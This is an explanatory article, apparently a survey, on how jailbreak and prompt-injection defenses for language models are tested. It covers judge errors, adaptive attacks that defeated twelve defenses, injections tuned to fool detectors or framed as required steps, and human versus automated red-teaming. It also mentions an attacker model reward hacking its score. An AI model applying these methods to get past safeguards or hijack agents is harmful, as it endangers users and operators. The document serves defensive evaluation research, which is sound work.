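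False successes accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, sends randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from such errors. It suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This corrects for false successes on average, but not for real successes the judge missed.

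An attacker that optimizes a score can learn to raise it without achieving the real goal, which is called reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. The attacker was meant to make the model output a particular phrase, and its score depended on how probable the phrase was. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised the score but showed little about the defense. The researchers checked their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had evaluated attacks with the same metric the attacks optimized, and recommended using a separate judge for the final score.

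A strong attack may also lead the judge to classify harmful output as harmless, so that a success counts as a failure, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 ways of attacking language-model judges and found that some, including combinations of several techniques, had high success rates. A judge may also miss a jailbreak because the answer is in an unfamiliar language or a code. Angell and colleagues therefore count any decoding of the answer as part of the judge's job.

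To check a low attack success rate, researchers should read answers the judge scored as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped these because there are so many and most are plain refusals, but a random sample would reduce the work. If people read 300 randomly chosen "failures" and find no jailbreaks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of all scored failures that are really successes. The bound depends on the readers' accuracy, and Rando and colleagues note that non-experts also struggle to tell whether technical instructions are dangerous.

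### When a defense trains on its own test

A test loses much of its value if the defense was built around it. Rando and colleagues give an extreme example of a defense that uses the test's judge as its own filter and blocks every answer the judge flags as unsafe. This defense would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

A more common form of the problem is training a model against the same attack that will later be used to test it. Mazeika and colleagues did this openly with R2D2, a defense they introduced alongside HarmBench in 2024. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one test case, too slow for ordinary training, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and used GCG to improve a few of them at each training step. The training made the model less likely to produce the compliant opening that GCG is designed to elicit and more likely to give a fixed refusal.

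GCG succeeded against R2D2 on 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B. The search couldn't reach a low loss against R2D2, no matter how many steps it took. R2D2 was more robust than a comparable model without the training against every attack tested, but the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues warned that broad robustness might require training against several different attacks.

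Andriushchenko and colleagues exploited this weakness. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts made of a request followed by a suffix, so they tried a prompt with a different structure, which included an example of an unsafe answer for the model to imitate.

| Attack on R2D2 | Success on 50 requests |
|---|---|
| Standard template | 8% |
| Standard template with random search, starting from earlier suffixes | 12% |
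| Prompt with an example | 90% |
| Prompt with an example and random search | 100% |

These four results are better evidence than comparing GCG's 5.9% with the final 100%, because the 5.9% came from a different list of requests and a different judge. They also show that the prompt's structure mattered far more than the random search. The prompt with an example worked less well on Llama-2, so it wasn't a stronger attack on every model.

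Later defenses repeated R2D2's pattern. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested three defenses trained on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which target prompt injection. All three failed against the attacks described in the next section. According to Nasr and colleagues, work on image classifiers had already shown that training on stored or weak attacks does not protect a model against stronger ones. In that work, only training that kept optimizing the attack as the model changed had produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. R2D2 did keep updating its attack, but it trained only on GCG suffixes, which are one kind of jailbreak.

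### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had learned many of these lessons from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker may typically change each pixel by up to about 3% of its full range. Researchers then measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

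Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on disrupting the gradients that standard attacks follow. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

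Another defense, thermometer encoding, converted each pixel's brightness into a row of zeros and ones. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by running the classifier with the real encoding but calculating gradients with a smooth approximation. The designers had also trained a version against their own attack and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. The new attack reduced that version's accuracy to 30%, which was lower than similar training achieved without the encoding. As with R2D2, results against the training attack were a poor guide to results against other attacks.

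In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to circumvent all 13 recent defenses they examined, even though almost all had been tested against attacks adapted to the defense. Some designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. Others had given their attack a goal that didn't match success, so even a perfect search could fail, as can happen with GCG. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapted attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defense.

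In the same year, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed attacker made of four attacks with preset settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient while staying within the permitted changes. Both adjust their step size automatically. The third also uses gradients but searches differently, and the fourth uses no gradients.

This variety helps with defenses that defeat one kind of search. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but can make the gradient of the usual loss so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A standard attack then stalls, although the classifier is no more robust. One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks uses a loss that such scaling doesn't affect, and another of its attacks uses no gradients.

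Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. Because the attack's settings were fixed, designers couldn't weaken it by choosing poor ones. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. Their position is therefore compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 defenses. It lists each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest known accuracy under any attack, so readers can see when a specialized attack has lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did.

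### Why language models are harder to test

AutoAttack's problem was precisely defined. The attacker may use any valid image within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The attack succeeds if the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong, and a program can check this without a judge. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so gradients usually show which small changes will help the attack.

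Jailbreak tests have none of these advantages. Researchers almost always let the attacker write any text, so there is no small region to search. Text consists of separate tokens, and changing one word can alter the model's behavior in ways a gradient doesn't predict. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. Rando and colleagues add that many successful jailbreaks use role-play, social pressure or a long conversation, which are hard to express as a mathematical objective.

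Success is also harder to define. Developers want to prevent "harmful" answers, but what counts as harmful depends on context, and reasonable people disagree about it. Even a clearly harmful output may not reveal a weakness. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. If the model complies, the user learns nothing new.

Rando and colleagues also report an opposing view that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images. A classifier must give the right answer for every image, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior, whatever the context. This might make a defense easier to build, since a developer can accept some unnecessary refusals, but testing it is no easier because the tester still has to search an unlimited range of prompts.

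No fixed attacker for language models has yet matched AutoAttack's record. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that no single method worked well enough on all their targets, and had to change the prompt, the search or the type of access between models. AI agents can now do some of this work. In 2026, the agents in *Claudini* designed new white-box attacks, which weakens the 2020 conclusion that people must tailor every attack themselves. But an agent that studies a defense and adapts its attack to it is not a fixed attacker, even if the whole process is automatic.

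## What happened when attacks were fitted to the defense

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, published attacks on twelve defenses. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates (ASRs) in their designers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The results support its case for well-funded, defense-aware attacks, but some of the highest success rates came from a general search that had no description of the defense.

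### Twelve defenses and three automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection. They followed each designer's own test procedure and added some benchmarks. They used HarmBench for the jailbreak defenses and AgentDojo for eight of the prompt-injection defenses. AgentDojo is a simulated environment in which an agent handles email, calendars and chat for a user while an attacker plants instructions in the text that the agent's tools return. They used 80 of its scenarios and counted an attack as a success if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

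The team ran GCG, as its inventors described it, against RPO. They also used a reinforcement-learning attack against RPO and three other defenses. This attack resembles PAIR, except that the attacker model also learns from one session to the next. In each of a session's five rounds, the attacker, a model without safety training, writes a candidate and receives the defended system's output and a score. The team ran 32 sessions for each test case, or 160 candidates, and used the scores to update the attacker's weights. The attack was defense-aware because the team fitted the scoring rule to the defense and gave the attacker the method section of the paper that introduced the defense.

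The attack on AgentDojo was an evolutionary search that kept a pool of candidate injections. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro read some past attempts and their results, then wrote eight new injections. The program tried each one on the defended agent, and a critic model scored the outcome from 1 to 10. The pool kept the best candidates of different lengths and styles so that one early success didn't displace other ideas. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

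| Defense | Problem and benchmark | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Jailbreak, HarmBench | Reinforcement learning; GCG | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak, HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection, forced phrase | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
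| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection, switched task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
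| MELON | Prompt injection, AgentDojo | Search | 76% uninformed, 95% informed |

The AgentDojo figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, whose two figures are for Llama-3.3-70B.

Nasr and colleagues chose for each defense the attack they expected to work best. This suits a test of vulnerability, which depends on the best attack available, though it would be an unfair way to compare defenses. The choice was coarser than it sounds, because all eight defenses on AgentDojo faced the same search attack and the other four faced the reinforcement-learning attack.

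The team warns that the figures may not be comparable across defenses. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded if the model gave harmful help. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get text past the check and switch the model from one classification task to another. The AgentDojo rows are safer to compare with each other when the agent runs on the same model.

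### Results by family

The defensive prompts made almost no difference. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 100% of scenarios with no defense, 99% with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can avoid following instructions in it, and 95% with Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. The median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defense and 14 with either one. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these injections, because the attacker's task still appears to be part of fulfilling that request.

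Training against attacks made prepared attacks much less effective but the search only slightly less effective. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. In Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original model and 5% against MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded 100% of the time against the original and 96% against MetaSecAlign, though the median number of queries it needed rose from 14 to 37.

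For the four filters, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score for each candidate. The attack succeeded against three of them in at least 90% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard did best, with the attack succeeding in 71% of scenarios, but it also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small security gains if adjusted to block fewer legitimate inputs. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block real notes.

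In the attack on Data Sentinel, the team fitted the score to the defense. Data Sentinel flags a text if it stops the detector from repeating a secret key, so the score rewarded a candidate both for making the target model give the attacker's answer and for leaving the detector likely to repeat the key. At first, all the attacker's candidates scored badly. Partway through training, a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that got past the check. Computing this score requires the key, which a real attacker wouldn't have. But an attacker who knew the design could run a private copy of the detector with their own key and get much the same signal.

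### Knowledge of the defense or a stronger search

The new attackers had more information about the defense than those in the designers' original tests, and they searched harder. The reinforcement-learning attacker had both advantages, so its results can't show how much each one mattered.

The best comparison comes from *MELON* (2025), which describes a defense that runs the agent twice. The first run is normal. For the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarize, and gives the agent the same tool outputs. An agent asked only to summarize has no reason to send an email or delete a file. If it tries to do so anyway, and the action closely matches one from the normal run, the instruction probably came from the tool outputs, so MELON flags an attack.

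Nasr and colleagues first ran their search without information about how MELON works. It broke 76% of scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B because it happened to find injections that the agent obeyed in the normal run and ignored in the other run. When they gave the search MELON's paper and code, it soon produced injections that told the agent to behave differently depending on its task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

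AgentDojo's stock attack had succeeded in 23% of scenarios with the same model and defense. Replacing it with a search raised the success rate to 76%, and adding knowledge of the defense raised it to 95%. Measured in percentage points, the search mattered almost three times as much as the knowledge (53 against 19). But the knowledge also cut the share of scenarios that resisted the attack from 24% to 5%.

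This comparison covers one defense and one model, and the team notes that results vary a lot between runs of the search. The uninformed search still received the defended agent's response to each attempt, and an attacker can learn a good deal about a defense from those responses without reading the paper. The comparison shows that this feedback can replace much of the knowledge an attacker would get from the paper.

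The results for RPO support the same conclusion. GCG, unchanged since 2023, succeeded 96% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning attack, whose attacker had RPO's method section, succeeded 98% of the time. The two weren't equally equipped, since GCG had gradients, which the other attack didn't need. The evolutionary search broke Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with settings the team never tuned. The team also saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defensive prompts and without them, so a defense-aware attacker had little to add.

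A fixed procedure can be a strong attacker if it runs against the defended system, gets informative feedback and has enough attempts. Many of the defense designers' original tests did not meet one or more of these conditions.

Knowing how a defense works matters more when it has a specific logical gap. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes an attack on the kind of check Data Sentinel uses. The injected text contains a condition that makes the detector return the secret key, as it would for clean input. Someone who understands the check can work this out directly, while a search has to find it by chance. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense, DRIFT. The assistants worked out the hidden prompts and assumptions, wrote attacks to suit them, and raised attack success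 rates by up to 50–60%. This takes little human expertise, so a designer can no longer assume that only a specialist would exploit the details.

### Changing the goal of the search

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke eight prompt-injection defenses by changing what the attack optimizes, as described in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They assumed the attacker had full access to the agent, the defense and all the prompts. They tested two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, in which a planted instruction is meant to make an agent do direct harm or steal data.

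For defenses that change only the prompt or the model, they ran GCG against the defended agent and had it aim for an opening that would lead to the attacker's tool call. A detector needs a second goal, because an injection that controls the agent is useless if the detector blocks it. They therefore minimized a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}},$$

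where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the agent becomes more likely to begin the attacker's action and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$ falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two goals equal weight. One trained detector had caught 61% of the plain injections. It caught 1% of the optimized ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

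A perplexity filter blocks GCG's garbled strings, so the attack adapted to it used a method that builds more natural text one token at a time. Another defense paraphrases incoming text, which ruins a carefully tuned string. The attack adapted to that defense optimized the input so that its paraphrase would contain a working attack. Every adapted attack succeeded in more than half of the cases.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the perplexity filter and the paraphraser with strings that GCG had optimized against the undefended agent, which allows a comparison between optimized attacks that were fitted to the defense and ones that were not.

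| Defense and agent | Optimized without the defense | Optimized for the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Fitting the attack to the defense raised its success by 26 to 52 points. That is more than knowledge of the defense added against MELON, probably because these two defenses target the kind of string that GCG produces. But here too, the fitted attacks used more computation as well as more knowledge. Against paraphrasing on Llama3-8B, for example, they ran 2,100 optimization steps in two stages, while the study's ordinary GCG attacks ran 500.

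A fitted attack can succeed often and still succeed less than it would without the defense. Zhan and colleagues tested this on 16 AgentDojo scenarios. GCG succeeded in 9 of them with no defense, in 7 when the agent's instructions warned it about injections, and in 5 with a language model as a detector. Sixteen scenarios are too few to establish that the defenses helped, but the comparison shows why a study should also run its strongest attack on the undefended system. Without that baseline, readers can tell that a defense is breakable but not whether it helps at all.

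### When the attack already fails without a defense

Nasr and colleagues ran both their search and AgentDojo's stock attack on undefended agents. The stock attack is static and puts the attacker's task into one prepared template.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
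| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. This is a floor effect, because no defense can lower an attack success rate that is already 0%. A designer who tested a new defense on GPT-5 Mini with this template could accurately report a 0% attack success rate, but the rate would have been the same without the defense. The search found successful attacks in 47% to 81% of scenarios on the same model.

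Floor effects become more common as models improve, because developers train new models on the attacks that older benchmarks contain. A stock attack that was informative when a benchmark came out may later be useless for evaluating any defense added to a newer model.

The search distinguishes between some of the defenses. Spotlighting lowered its success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop of about 22 of the 80 scenarios, which is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The apparent rise from 75% to 81% with Protect AI is a difference of only about five scenarios. It was also measured on a slightly different set, because the team left out tasks in which this filter would have deleted the secret the attacker wanted.

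A strong attack can have the opposite problem, succeeding so often that small differences in the strength of defenses don't show. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search broke every undefended scenario and still came close to 100% against several defenses. The number of queries can help distinguish these defenses. Protect AI and PromptGuard let the search succeed 90% and 94% of the time, but raised the median number of queries from 13 to 30 and 21, respectively. These medians exclude the scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate how many more queries the defenses required.

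Nasr and colleagues believe they could also break GPT-5 Mini with high success if they had a larger budget. They didn't test this, and most of their searches had stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Several separate runs per scenario would probably help more than one longer run.

### More rounds against the same models

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) isolated the effect of repeated attempts more cleanly. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, mostly about prompt injection and leaks of private data. In one, a model writes the final verdict on a conference paper, and the attacker controls the authors' rebuttal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five contests for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in total.

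Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw its own earlier attempts, the defender's answers and the scorer's feedback. The defender started fresh each round, as it would if an attacker kept opening new sessions. A program checked the output for a specific violation, such as a secret password or a forbidden approval. The attacker was fixed, even though it used feedback, because no one altered the attack for a particular defender.

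Jain and colleagues then counted how many contests the attacker would have won if they had stopped earlier.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The scenarios, models and scoring are the same in every row, but a one-round test would have made all three models look almost invulnerable. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the last row isn't an upper limit. In their conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, but the pattern is the same. The rows for shorter tests come from contests planned for 15 rounds, so an attacker told that it had only one attempt might have used it differently.

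More rounds give an attacker more tries and more information. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues ran a version in which the attacker still had 15 attempts but couldn't see its earlier ones or the replies. It won none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 when it could see that history. The test covered only three scenarios, but the gap is large, so testing a defense with 15 unrelated prompts is not equivalent to testing it with a 15-round attack.

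The results also depended on the attacker model. Across all three defenders, Opus won 16.8% of its contests as attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. With identical instructions and budgets, a researcher who picked GPT-5.4 would have recorded about a third as many defender failures as one who picked Opus. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker model's own refusals can limit what it finds.

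A further experiment added a defense to the defender's prompt, a paragraph telling the model to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Opus was the attacker throughout. Across six scenarios, its successes fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. In the conference-paper scenario they fell from 13 of 45 to none, while in a scenario about a leaked password they stayed at 18 of 45. Only the defender's prompt changed, so the attacker had to discover the new rule by trial and error. By the rule of three, no successes in 45 contests is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% for that attacker, but it gives no bound for one that has read the paragraph.

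### Should tests assume an attacker with ample resources?

Nasr and colleagues allow their attacker ample computing power. This is normal in cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure only if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. They accept that a defense could also rely on computational difficulty, but they don't think one qualifies if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

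One objection is that most real attackers don't fit their attacks to the defense. They copy a prompt from a website, try it a few times and move on. An attacker who plants an injection in a web page usually can't see how the victim's agent responds, let alone read a filter's confidence score. A company can also limit queries and suspend accounts that keep probing its system. If a defense forces an attacker to make hundreds of attempts, those attempts may reveal the attacker.

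The available measurements weaken this objection to assuming ample resources, but they don't remove it. The successful attacks often needed few resources. The median number of queries before the search's first success ranged from 13 to 110 across models and defenses. Zhan and colleagues needed about half an hour on a single GPU to produce each of their strings. An attacker can also do the most demanding work on a private copy of the system and send only the finished attack.

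Successful attacks can also be reused, at least against the same model. Jain and colleagues saved the input sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed each three times against every model. The replays worked in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two. One well-funded attacker can therefore supply attacks to many casual attackers, although an attack may need new work for each target.

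Restrictions on the attacker make a difference in some settings. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds and left the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. A company that can link an attacker's attempts should be able to benefit from such memory, but not if the attacker opens new accounts or practices elsewhere.

The disagreement is partly about what a defense paper claims. If it claims that a defense is robust, a generous attack budget is appropriate, because an attack that fails on a small budget may have stopped too soon. A more modest claim is that a defense triples the resources an attacker needs. Testing that claim requires measuring those resources, and the claim can hold even if the defense eventually breaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero, and few of them made the more modest claim.

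### Filters against casual attackers, and designs that the study left out

Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to add and can block some unsophisticated attacks, which makes them useful as one layer among several. If the stock attack stands in for a casual attacker, their table supports this only for some filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the stock attack's success rate from 30% to 0% and Protect AI halved it, but PromptGuard and Model Armor only lowered it to 26% and 28%. A filter therefore has to be tested against simple attacks before anyone can credit it with stopping them.

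The study also left out plan-then-execute designs, such as CaMeL, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. In these designs, the system decides which actions the agent will take before reading any untrusted text, so an injection in that text can't add a new action to the plan. The results therefore cover only defenses that let the model choose its actions after reading the attacker's text, and they don't show that every known defense fails.

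This protection makes plan-then-execute designs less flexible. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", and Nasr and colleagues say the restriction noticeably reduces usefulness. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. On other tasks, a low attack success rate follows from the system's structure, and confirming it doesn't require a search for attacks.

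Ordinary program code can offer similar protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups against a language-model attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was supposed to keep. The only defense that held was a check in the application's code, which examined each response before the user received it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks weren't independent trials, because they came from one attacker that built on its earlier attempts. Keeping a known secret out of an answer is also a narrower job than stopping an agent from taking a harmful action. Still, the result shows that a persistent attacker doesn't break every defense, which makes its successes against the other setups more informative.

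### How the designers of MetaSecAlign responded

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the twelve defenses. In a later revision, Chen and colleagues accept the criticism. They cite Nasr and colleagues' search among the attacks that still defeat the model, and write that prompt injection "is not solved". Their own results support this. On a benchmark of simple instructions, prepared attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, while GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time. GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, so the training roughly halved its success rate. Prepared attacks alone would have suggested that the training had nearly solved the problem.

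Some of the same researchers have since changed how they train models. *SecPO* (2026) generates new attacks during training, as R2D2 did with GCG for jailbreaks, instead of relying on a stored set. At each step, an attacker model proposes several injections, the model in training responds to them, a judge scores the responses, and the most effective injection becomes the next training example. *SecPO* adapts the attacker's and judge's instructions from PAIR. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote the paper, had built the evolutionary search that broke MetaSecAlign.

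*SecOPD* (2026) instead trains the model with more detailed feedback on its own responses. Its designers tested it with PISmith, another group's published attack. On Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith succeeded 94.0% of the time against MetaSecAlign's training method and 9.0% against SecOPD. The 9.0% is a lower bound, since an attack designed for SecOPD might do better, but the drop from 94.0% is still a large improvement. On AgentDojo, the attack success rates were 5.5% and 4.7% respectively, so a comparison on that benchmark alone would have missed nearly all of the difference.

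## Human red-teamers compared with automated attackers

A red-teamer attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. Nasr and colleagues point out that for image classifiers, simple algorithms found far better attacks than any person could, so researchers had little reason to involve people. Attacks on language models are usually written text, and people have often written better ones than algorithms have. The size of their advantage is less clear, because people and algorithms rarely work under the same conditions.

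### Professional red-teamers against four jailbreak defenses

In 2024, designers of jailbreak defenses mostly tested them with automated attacks that send a single message. Li, Han and colleagues instead had professional red-teamers hold whole conversations with the defended models (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024). Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. All had university degrees, and a few had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

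The human red-teamers worked through a chat window, without access to gradients or token probabilities. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first red-teamer got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another red-teamer tried. At most three people could therefore work on a request, for up to 90 minutes in total.

The targets were four defenses built on the small open model Llama-3-8B. RR and CYGNET use the Circuit Breakers method, LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with HarmBench's default settings. The table gives the share of 240 HarmBench requests on which each attacker succeeded.

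| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | Not tested |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | Not tested |

CYGNET was a closed system, so Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on it. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for several such attacks, though they may have given the model different instructions.

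The automated attacks were also a poor guide to which defense was stronger. Their success rates against RR and LAT differed by less than two percentage points, while the red-teamers' success rate was 24 points higher against LAT than against RR.

Differences in judging don't explain the gap. A human jailbreak counted only if two people and GPT-4o approved it, while an automated one needed only one person and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also read 100 automated answers that GPT-4o had scored as harmless and found no jailbreaks. By the rule of three, GPT-4o could still have missed jailbreaks in up to about 3% of the automated answers it scored as harmless, which is too few to close the gaps on RR and LAT.

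The red-teamers' comments suggest that they succeeded partly because they worked out how each defense behaved and adapted to it. Several noticed that RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, and learned to avoid those words. One relied on a particular trick against CYGNET, found that it hardly ever worked on LAT, and invented another. The standard algorithms, with their default settings, couldn't adapt in the same way.

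Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. They left out the models' answers and removed jailbreaks that might contain sensitive information.

### Objections to the comparison

Li and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. They limited the people by time and the algorithms by steps or computation, and there is no obvious way to convert one limit into the other. The group of red-teamers changed during the study, and their skill may have varied. People also cost "orders of magnitude" more than the automated attacks, but the study gives no dollar figure for either. Li and colleagues accept that a comparison at equal cost might produce a different result.

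They reply that real attackers could spend longer than 30 minutes, and would usually want answers to a few requests rather than 240. They also say the results establish only that the defenses were vulnerable to human red-teaming, not that it is superior. This answers the objections as far as the defenses are concerned, since a 75% success rate counts against LAT however much effort it took. It doesn't settle whether people would beat an automated attacker with the same budget.

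The study also let the human red-teamers hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had a single turn. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, so some of the humans' advantage may have come from the conversation. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code wasn't yet available. They suggest limiting people to one turn in future work, which would help separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns.

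A further experiment shows how hard human effort is to measure. Li and colleagues used 43 biology questions to test a model that had undergone "unlearning", a treatment meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The red-teamers weren't biosecurity specialists and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so they got unlimited time per question, and the experiment ended after 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to 51% of the questions, compared with 26% for the six automated attacks combined. Successful attempts took an average of 20.5 minutes. At that rate, the 22 successes took less than eight of the 240 hours, and most of the rest presumably went into failed attempts. The average time per successful attempt therefore greatly understates the effort needed to get each success.

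### An open contest against an automated search

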